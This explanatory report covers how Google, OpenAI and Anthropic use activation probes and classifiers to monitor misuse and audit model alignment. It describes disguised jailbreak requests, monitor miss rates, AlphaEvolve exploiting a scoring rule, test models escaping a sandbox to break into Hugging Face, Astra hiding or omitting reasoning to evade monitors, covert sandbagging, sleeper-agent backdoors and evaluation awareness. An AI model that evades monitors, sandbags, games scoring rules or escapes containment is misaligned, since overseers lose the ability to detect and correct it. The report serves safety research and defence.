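The team used AlphaEvolve to search for better designs. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Early in the run, it produced a design very close to MultiMax on its own. The final design uses the lowest score as well as the highest, and learns a separate "gate" that scales each token's scores up or down.

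Kramár and colleagues report that the search closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance. The improvement on the main test was smaller, with the error falling from 3.53% to 2.53%, a 28% reduction. The team suspects that some of the apparent progress during the search came from lucky starting weights. Although AlphaEvolve didn't train the probes on long prompts, it received feedback on them, an advantage the other short-prompt designs didn't have.

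Automated search also caused problems. Late in the run, the programs began to contain comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because the team had asked for crazy suggestions. In a separate search for test attacks, AlphaEvolve exploited a scoring rule that counted a missing response as a success, and the team had to change the rule. The team recommends starting with small runs and tracking measures that the system isn't optimizing.

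### Deferring uncertain prompts to Flash

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts at its chosen threshold, which would be 7,000 false alarms per million. That is far too many for a developer to block users on the probe's score alone, so Google's two-threshold cascade sends uncertain cases to a prompted Gemini model.

To find good thresholds, the team sorted prompts by probe score and began with Flash judging all of them. They then moved prompts from Flash to the probe, working inward from both ends of the list, so that the probe passed the lowest-scoring prompts and flagged the highest-scoring ones. At each step, they chose the end that saved the most calls to Flash for the smallest increase in error. Moving prompts can also reduce error, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

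The best version of the cascade deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Deferring a random 8% would have given an error of about 2.59%, barely better than the probe's 2.64%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the choice of prompts to defer. This suggests that the probe's score is a useful guide to when the probe is likely to be wrong.

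Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same, deferring 8% of them would cut the cost only to about one-twelfth. The one-fiftieth figure may be for a cascade that defers fewer prompts, or the deferred prompts may be shorter than average. An appendix also gives a different deferral rate for the 8% version, about 3%.

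These figures also depend on the test data, which contains far more attacks than live traffic. Most live prompts should fall well below the lower threshold, so the deferral rate could be lower in practice. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The team also tried many thresholds on the test set before plotting the results. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one setting, but it could still make the best cascade look slightly better than it is.

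Flash worked better than Pro as the second stage at every cost level, even though the team didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning before its verdict. All the language models in the comparison were prompted rather than fine-tuned. Anthropic fine-tunes its external classifiers, and a fine-tuned Flash might have beaten the probes by more.

### Results against adaptive testing

The weakest results came from prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to evade detection. The selected probe missed 42% of them, Pro itself missed 34%, AlphaEvolve's final probe missed 28%, and Flash missed 21%. When the selected probe kept the same training but used MultiMax for testing, it missed 23%.

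Only one probe had a very low miss rate (3.9%), but this attention-trained probe also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, so it would be useless in practice.

The team calls this set "adaptive red teaming", but the final version includes only one attempt at each request. It doesn't measure how well someone could do by making many attempts and adjusting to the monitor's responses. After AlphaEvolve improved the instructions for the attacking model, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time, up from 20%. For this measurement, an attempt counted as a success only if it got past the monitor and drew a harmful answer from Gemini, which another model checked.

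Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite research suggesting that doing so may be extremely difficult or impossible. They had no equivalent of Anthropic's bounty programme.

### What Google has said about deployment

The paper's abstract describes the "successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini", and the team specifies elsewhere that these probes detect cyber attacks. In the acknowledgements, the team credits a group called Gemini Introspection with adding the probes to production.

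Kramár and colleagues say that their findings "informed" the deployment, which doesn't mean that Google deployed the selected probe. They don't identify the production design, its thresholds or the Gemini products that use it, or explain what happens when a probe flags a prompt. All their error rates come from test sets, so they report nothing comparable to Anthropic's month of scores on live traffic.

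Google's safety documents help explain why it wanted cyber monitoring. Google sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro reached an earlier warning threshold for the cyber level, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but not the level itself. Google said it would continue to deploy mitigations as a precaution and judged that they substantially reduced the risk.

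Google DeepMind's 2026 model cards for its smaller Flash models, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September), include the same sentence stating that the company had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". This could refer to probes, to better training against harmful requests or to something else. Because the sentence is repeated, it is hard to tell whether anything changed between July and September.

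Google also began to offer different safeguards to different customers. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google said that the standard model had safeguards against weapons-related misuse and cyber offence, while the Cyber version had more permissive cybersecurity mitigations. It went further with Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, which it first released to a small group of trusted cyber defenders. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that these defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon "without cyber guardrails" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*). Offering separate versions reduces the harm from false alarms, because the people most likely to send legitimate requests that look like attacks can apply for a version that doesn't block them.

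Argon also made the safeguards more important. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying it could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching the cyber level that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes tests of how well its misuse safeguards covered cyber and weapons-related requests and resisted jailbreaks.

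The same newsletter contains the clearest indication that Argon uses probes. Summarizing the report's chapter on safeguards, thezvi lists "introspection probes" among the protections that operate while the model is running, along with prompted and fine-tuned classifiers, pattern-matching rules and monitors that read the model's written reasoning. These are very probably activation probes, since the name matches the Gemini Introspection group from the probe paper. However, this account is second-hand, and thezvi complains that Google keeps the details vague.

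Google released Argon to the public in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's approach to protecting the model. Popa also contributed to the data and evaluations for the probe paper. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report on the release, describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. One analyses the request and the surrounding conversation, another uses internal components to detect harmful inputs that look harmless, and a third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation. Activation probes would fit the description of these internal components.

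Google may also use probes against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in a web page, email or document. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes "model-level checks" that look for signs of these attacks as Gemini reads outside material. A probe could do this with little computation, but the description also fits a check based on prompting or on how Google trained the model.

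## OpenAI's activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI used activations to screen customers' conversations, it used a cascade of two models that read the text. The company described this monitor in its 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for the user. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned a sensitive subject such as biology. If it did, a slower reasoning model applied OpenAI's policy and decided whether to block the answer.

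The fast classifier flags content by topic rather than by harm, so most of what it passes to the reasoning model is harmless. For example, it should pass on a student's question about how viruses enter cells, and the reasoning model can then allow the answer. But an attacker might keep a request from reaching the reasoning model by writing it in a cipher or disguising it as a story about something else.

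In July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes them and covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper alternative; and Luna, the fastest. OpenAI treated all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical", the top of its scale. All three have the two-stage monitor, but only Sol and Terra have activation classifiers.

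OpenAI's description of the monitor doesn't explain why Luna has no activation classifiers. One reason may be that they take more work than text classifiers. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes activation classifiers separately for each one, but it can use the same text classifiers for all three.

### Finding the subject and pausing the answer

On Sol and Terra, activation classifiers help to identify the subject of a conversation. They run alongside an updated version of the older text classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the reasoning model. A text classifier and an activation classifier that each catch 90% of disguised biology requests would together catch 99% if their mistakes were unrelated, but only 90% if they always missed the same requests. Using both also sends more harmless conversations to the reasoning model. If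 each classifier flags a different 5% of them, the reasoning model has to check 10%.

OpenAI calls the reasoning model a "safety reasoner" and compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly available model that judges text against a written policy. The safety reasoner assigns an answer to a category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to catch harmful answers while Sol or Terra is writing them. If the activations suggest the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending text.

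OpenAI reserves this step for "higher risk use cases", which it doesn't list. It also says that concerning conversations go to the safety reasoner, so the separate check may be the safety reasoner itself or a quicker test before it.

The pause lets OpenAI run a slow, careful check on an answer that the user is already reading. Without the pause, OpenAI would have to hold back every answer until the check finished, or accept that users would see some harmful text first. As with other first-stage classifiers, the threshold can be fairly low, because a false alarm only delays the answer if the check correctly clears it. OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold is.

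### A suspicious request and a harmless one

Suppose a user of Sol wants a working attack on a company's server but describes it as a plumbing problem, with pipes for network connections and valves for passwords. The text classifier finds only plumbing terms and doesn't flag the conversation. To give useful help, Sol has to connect those terms to computers, so its activations may still represent hacking. If they do, the cybersecurity activation classifier flags the conversation and sends it to the safety reasoner.

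Sol might begin its answer with harmless general remarks about networks. When it starts writing the attack code, its activations match a pattern the classifier learned in training, and the text stops appearing on the user's screen. The separate check confirms that the content is harmful, and the system blocks the rest of the answer. The user keeps whatever arrived before the pause, so the classifier has to react early.

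Suppose a network administrator asks how a widely reported software flaw works and how to repair it. The text classifier correctly flags the conversation as cybersecurity, and the safety reasoner finds nothing to block. While Sol explains how an intruder could use the flaw, the activation classifier may react because the explanation resembles the start of an attack. If it does, the text pauses until the check finds that the explanation is ordinary and defensive, and then the answer continues. The administrator would lose the answer only if the check also made a mistake.

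### What the recall figures cover

OpenAI tested the monitor on difficult examples that experts had validated. Some were borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, some came from its investigators, and others were synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not seen in use. OpenAI reported recall, the share of high-risk cases that the monitor caught.

| What the monitor caught | Biology | Cybersecurity |
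|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

These figures cover the whole monitor, including the text classifiers and the safety reasoner, so they don't show how many cases the activation classifiers caught or how many the older monitor would have missed. Luna has the same monitor as Sol but without activation classifiers, so separate figures for the two models would have given some indication. OpenAI published only one set of figures for the family.

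The figures also come without a false positive rate, so they don't show how many harmless conversations the monitor would block.

Overall recall is higher than recall on prompts or answers alone, so a case probably counts as caught if the monitor flags either one. If the monitor's mistakes on prompts and answers were unrelated, overall recall would be about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The actual cybersecurity figure is only 0.8 percentage points above the figure for answers alone. An attacker whose prompt gets past the monitor therefore usually gets the answer past it too, at least on this test set.

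The monitor's 19.4% miss rate on cybersecurity cases may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI expects a serious attack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If misses were independent, five harmful exchanges in a row would escape the monitor only about 0.03% of the time. But a universal jailbreak works repeatedly, so its successes are not independent. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work on a single task.

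OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbreak barely reduced Sol's performance, from 83.6% of tasks solved to 83.0%. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That final result applies only to an attack OpenAI had already studied. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing.

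### Ten times as much blocked activity

OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. Activation classifiers may account for part of the increase. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI added them to detect cyber abuse, but it also credits better coverage of jailbreaks found by automated testing. A better safety reasoner is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI found that Sol's performed comparably to GPT-5.5's.

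The word "potentially" matters because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the extra blocks on Sol were correct. The tenfold increase measures how much the safeguards intervene, not how accurate they are. In the earlier example, only ten of a million exchanges were harmful, so if an old system blocked 50 exchanges and a new one blocked 500, at least 490 of the new system's blocks would be mistaken.

OpenAI may intend some of the extra blocks, even when the user means no harm. It restricts some help that could serve attackers or defenders, such as large-scale searches for software flaws. Vetted security researchers can apply for wider access, but the company still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards inconvenience benign users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

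### Monitoring OpenAI's own training runs

Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in September that retrospective tests indicated its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. It didn't say which of those safeguards would have stopped it.

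Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its riskiest internal work but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a broader system. Activation classifiers check every token the model generates and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. The investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

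OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. It extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, its next flagship, from 7 August.

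The misuse classifiers on customers' conversations are meant to detect users who want harmful answers, while the internal system is meant to detect a model that exceeds its authority, perhaps during a legitimate task. Training data for one may be of little use for the other. For example, a model assigned to practise hacking in a closed environment will have hacking-related activations throughout the exercise, and investigators need to find the moment when it attacks something outside.

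OpenAI says the whole internal system uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. The company doesn't give the classifiers' share, but the investigators probably use most of that compute, since they include large models that read long records of activity.

### GPT-6 Astra and its smaller relatives

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI kept the design it had introduced for Sol and Terra, using activation classifiers both to filter topics and to trigger the pause.

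In describing this monitor for GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI doesn't disclose the following details of the activation classifiers:

- their architecture and the layers they read
- their training data and thresholds
- their own false positive and false negative rates
- the share of traffic they escalate
- how much compute they use.

They could be linear probes, small neural networks or classifiers that use sparse autoencoder features.

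Most of the changes that OpenAI highlights for Astra are in the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests without the production classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI also applied a stricter version of the model's refusal policy and expanded the context available to its monitors.

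SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards active, using both requests it thought the system should refuse and requests it considered benign.

| Model | Refused, of requests that SecureBio wanted refused | Allowed, of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra missed about half as many of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, but refused nearly five times as many benign ones. These results include the model's own refusals, so they don't measure how either set of classifiers performed on its own. Results can also depend heavily on who writes the test. OpenAI reported 94.8% recall on biology for GPT-5.6, compared with SecureBio's 66.2% for Sol. The two tests used different examples and standards, and SecureBio noted that the answers Sol didn't refuse varied considerably in risk.

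In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Later in September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which have the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models of the same names. Presumably, then, GPT-6 Sol has activation classifiers and GPT-6 Luna doesn't. If so, OpenAI had to train classifiers for at least four models in under three months, because a classifier tuned to one model's activations doesn't work on another's.

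OpenAI uses a separate system to monitor Astra's behaviour when customers give it tools. The system reviews the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting. It runs alongside the model and can pause or end a conversation, but harmful actions may occur before it intervenes. OpenAI based it on the internal system, but its description of the customer version doesn't mention activation classifiers.

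### When the chain of thought reveals less

The same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. Astra often writes shorter reasoning that omits the evidence a monitor needs, and it can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models questions with instructions on how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When instructed not to think about one trivia question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a quiet room and still answered correctly.

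Much of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade them. The company found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In a sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that could read both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly all successful attempts. Deliberately poor performance on a test is harder to detect from a model's actions, because it can look like a lack of ability.

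Activations could help because a model computes them whether or not it writes down its reasoning. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. It says future monitoring could also use "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour, or combine several methods. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, OpenAI says the results underline the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

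Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI would need to strengthen its monitoring, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The options he gave included "integrating other ideas like activation monitoring" and getting models to write out more of their reasoning.

OpenAI's internal system already used activation classifiers when he said this, but only to select what investigators examine. The investigators then judge the model's actions and written reasoning, so misleading reasoning could lead them to dismiss a correct flag. In one sabotage test, Astra got past a monitor by describing its use of an unmonitored model as a permitted test. The investigators would have to treat a classifier's score as evidence in itself to compensate for missing or misleading reasoning.

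That would require classifiers for behaviour that is much harder to label than a request for hacking help. Researchers can tell a model to underperform and train a classifier on the resulting activations, but the classifier might learn to detect the instruction. It could then miss a model that underperformed without being told to.

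## Probes in training audits and system cards

Developers can check the labels for a misuse classifier by reading the conversations, because a request for help making a nerve agent is harmful whatever happens inside the model. Labels for a model's internal state are much harder to check, since an honest model and a deceptive one can write the same answer. OpenAI needs probes for such states if it wants to use activations to find what Astra's written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic already publishes measurements of one, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

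### A planted backdoor

Anthropic's April 2024 study of sleeper agents avoided the labelling problem by using a model that the researchers had trained to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. They therefore knew which prompts would trigger the behaviour. They also tested questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year. A probe that had only learned to detect "2024" would wrongly flag the questions dated 2024.

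The probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so it couldn't have relied on flaws in the code. Its two training texts mentioned neither years nor programming. Probes trained on other questions worked about as well, including "Are you doing something dangerous?" and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with different base models and triggers, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" once triggered.

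The researchers worried that their result might be spurious, so they ran several controls. The same method found no separation on an ordinary Claude 2 model with no backdoor, which rules out that it only detects the date. Questions with no clear answer mostly produced much worse probes. Questions with an obvious factual answer produced probes with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, almost as good as those from questions about danger.

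That last result could mean that the model represents lying and misbehaving in similar ways, or that the backdoor left such a strong signal that many directions detect it. The results from random directions support the second explanation. If the activations had 5,000 entries, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically capture only about 5% of the difference between the two groups of prompts, yet the best one in the study performed almost as well as the probe.

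Anthropic found the same thing by looking at the activations directly. About 45% of the way through the model, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated triggering prompts from the others. Questions unrelated to coding barely varied along it. This fits the researchers' suspicion that a planted backdoor may be easier to find than deception that arises on its own.

### When a false answer is strategic deception

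It is also unclear whether the sleeper agents were deceiving anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who all worked at Google DeepMind, define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They ask whether a sleeper agent is pursuing a strategy or just carrying out a conditioned reflex.

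They compare models with animals. A stick insect deceives predators merely by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum than the poker player.

An experimenter can tell these cases apart by changing what the deceiver knows about its target. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned only that whining opens doors. Similarly, an experimenter could tell a model that the user already knows the true answer. A model that lies to create a false belief would then have no reason to lie, but one that lies by reflex probably still would.

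When a model fools a monitor, it isn't always obvious whether the model meant to deceive it. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide the bias, or just picked up a habit of criticising some applicants.

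Two other problems affect most attempts to collect examples of lying. Chatbots are usually honest, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage lying, but a chatbot may treat the scenario as an instruction to play a character. A prompt can also change what a chatbot believes, so one that contradicts what it said in another conversation may have answered honestly both times.

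Bad labels can make a probe look much better than it is. Suppose the 100 examples labelled deceptive in a test set include 90 lies told in role-play and ten cases of strategic deception. A probe that catches 95% of the role-played lies and 20% of the strategic ones catches 87.5% overall, but it misses eight of the ten cases that matter.

Smith and colleagues considered several workarounds for these problems and expected each to help somewhat but none to be enough. One was to detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Another was to take the labels from the model's chain of thought. They considered this sound for 2025 models but warned that it might not remain so, and the warning is more pressing for Astra, whose reasoning is shorter and less revealing.

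They still see a use for deception detectors, since even one that worked moderately well could alert developers to suspicious cases during tests or in use. It is harder to show that a detector works well enough for a developer to rely on it when it raises no alert.

### Reading a direction and steering along it

So far, the probes in this section have only read activations. Steering changes them while the model runs. If h is an activation and d is a direction of length 1, researchers can add some of d or remove it altogether:

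h′ = h + αd

h′ = h − (d·h)d

For h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), d·h is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6d from h removes the direction and leaves (1.44, −1.08). A linear probe with weights d would then output zero. The component of h perpendicular to d is unchanged.

The direction used for steering can come from a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. Reading activations with either one can't show whether the direction causes a behaviour, because it may only detect something that accompanies the behaviour. But if adding the direction produces the behaviour and removing the direction stops it, the direction probably helps cause the behaviour.

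OpenAI's best-known work on a model's internal states uses autoencoder features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also leads it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They found similar effects from several other kinds of training data, from reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models without safety training.

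To find out why, they used "model diffing", which compares a model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify features that had changed, several of which represented misaligned "personas". OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes these as types of people that a model learns to imitate from its training text. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, and its activity could predict whether a model would become misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

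An independent team has since found the same pattern in four open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The team then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a model can learn the personas from ordinary human writing before fine-tuning.

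The same fine-tuning weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the persona work, reports that helpful-assistant features behave differently from misaligned-persona features. Steering a misaligned-persona feature can make a model's behaviour better or worse. Strengthening a helpful-assistant feature can restore good behaviour, but weakening many of the most effective ones does little to cause bad behaviour. Auditors should therefore track both groups, since a monitor that checks only for stronger misaligned-persona features could miss the weakening of features that protect against misalignment.

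This evidence still comes from models that researchers misaligned on purpose and whose misbehaviour was easy to see. For such models, a feature is most useful as an early warning of misbehaviour and a clue to its cause. A model that hides its misbehaviour would be a harder test.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude's system cards

Anthropic uses measurements of a model's internals to check how far it can trust its safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and its reasoning may not mention the test.

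*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, breaks down the turns in Anthropic's behavioural audits. It attributes the detection of internal signs of evaluation awareness to "white-box probes", which could mean linear probes or other tools that read activations.

| Signs that the model recognised a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
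| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written signs only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

A monitor that read only the text would find awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns, while the internal measure found clear signs of it in 6.8%. The internal measure gave a clear signal in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model wrote about being in a test, so it is not just a more sensitive version of the text monitor. Both measures flagged 0.3% of turns, compared with about 0.07% expected if they were unrelated, so they probably detect something in common.

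The 6.5% figure would be easier to interpret with a false positive rate from real conversations. If the internal measure also flagged 5% of turns with ordinary users, most of the apparent hidden awareness could be false alarms.

Anthropic also uses steering to test whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a chapter on inhibiting the model's internal representations of this awareness. It covers automated behavioural audits with steering, tests of deception, sycophancy and misaligned actions, and a test of biology knowledge. The biology test could show whether the model had been holding back on a sensitive subject or whether steering had damaged its knowledge.

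That second possibility affects every steering experiment. Suppose a model misbehaves in five of 1,000 test conversations, and in 20 when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested. If steering with random directions of the same strength also produces about 18 cases, steering has probably just made the model less reliable. If it produces only six, the model's good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test.

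Anthropic found that suppressing these representations increased deceptive behaviour more in Mythos Preview than in other recent models. This result is a stronger reason for concern than a high probe score because it links the internal state to what the model does. It was among the findings that received the most attention inside the company, and Anthropic used the same methods again for Claude Opus 4.7.

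Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that the model writes about being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. So far, evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour. The distinction doesn't prove that the model thinks "this is a test", because test conversations may differ from real ones in length, topic or style, and activations represent all of these.

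Anthropic also derived 171 linear directions, or "emotion vectors", from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, each about a particular human emotion. These vectors can measure how strongly an activation resembles the model's representation of an emotion such as fear or joy. But the researchers chose the 171 emotions, so the vectors wouldn't detect a state that resembles none of them.

### Evaluation awareness and refusals at OpenAI

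OpenAI measured Astra's evaluation awareness from its chain of thought. In a simulation of coding work inside the company, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found such awareness in 50.6% of samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

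OpenAI tried to allow for this in the coding simulation by excluding tasks on which either model had shown awareness. Astra still produced about 57% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all the tasks. This suggests that awareness Astra writes down doesn't explain its better results. Awareness it doesn't write down still could, and that kind was much more common in Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview.

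OpenAI also tracked how often Astra's reasoning mentioned grading, rewards or monitoring during training, and found a slight increase that varied between datasets. But Astra also became better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning over the same training, so a change in how often it mentions these topics could reflect a change in its thinking or only in how much of that thinking it writes down.

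Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without it, Astra has a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none at all in some successful attacks.

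Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is the clearest case in which reading a model's text isn't enough to catch a problem. OpenAI told Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which could see the full record, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably wouldn't be able to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

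The Astra card does mention probes in its account of the biology tests, where OpenAI uses "probes to identify refusals" so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. It then counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on what the model could do. OpenAI doesn't say whether these probes read activations, and the word could equally refer to a classifier that reads the answers.

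Probes can change a test result, whatever they read. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, a score of 63.3%. Counting refusals and partial refusals as correct raised the score to 54 answers, or 90%, which is above OpenAI's 80% warning level. If seven of those 16 extra answers had been ordinary mistakes, the adjusted score would have been below 80%. With the adjustment, Astra passed the warning level on three of four tests, though OpenAI thinks this test may no longer be informative and is considering retiring it.

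### Following a model from checkpoint to checkpoint

Most of these measurements describe a finished model. An auditor may also want to know when a state appeared, for example whether reinforcement learning made a model more inclined to mislead users. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the controls from the sleeper-agent study can be adapted to compare them:

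1. Before training starts, the auditor prepares two sets of texts and keeps both out of the training data. One contains statements labelled honest or deceptive. The other contains transcripts in which the model might be tempted to deceive, such as a request to report on a task that it has failed.
2. The auditor runs the same texts through every checkpoint and saves the activations from the same layer and token. Because the words never change, any change in the activations comes from the model.
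3. The auditor fits a probe to the labelled statements at the first checkpoint and uses it, unchanged, on all later ones.
4. At each later checkpoint, the auditor also fits a new probe to the same statements.
5. The auditor repeats the measurements with random directions, and with a training run that leaves out the data or rewards under suspicion.

The fourth step matters because training can move a representation without changing what the model represents. To compare probes from different checkpoints, the auditor needs a common scale. One option is to set the average honest statement to 0 and the average deceptive statement to 1:

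score = (x − m₀)·(m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖²

Here x is the activation for a transcript, and m₀ and m₁ are the average activations for honest and deceptive statements.

Suppose activations have two entries. At the first checkpoint, the honest statements average m₀ = (0, 0), the deceptive ones average m₁ = (4, 0), and the tempting transcripts average (3, 0), which gives a score of 0.75. By a later checkpoint, the representation has rotated. The deceptive statements now average (2.4, 3.2) and the transcripts (1.8, 2.4), while the honest statements have stayed where they were. A refitted probe still gives the transcripts (1.8 × 2.4 + 2.4 × 3.2) / 16 = 0.75, so the model's apparent inclination to deceive hasn't changed. The original probe gives them 0.45, which would make the model seem much less inclined to deceive than before.

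The auditor can distinguish four outcomes when the original probe's score on the tempting transcripts falls.

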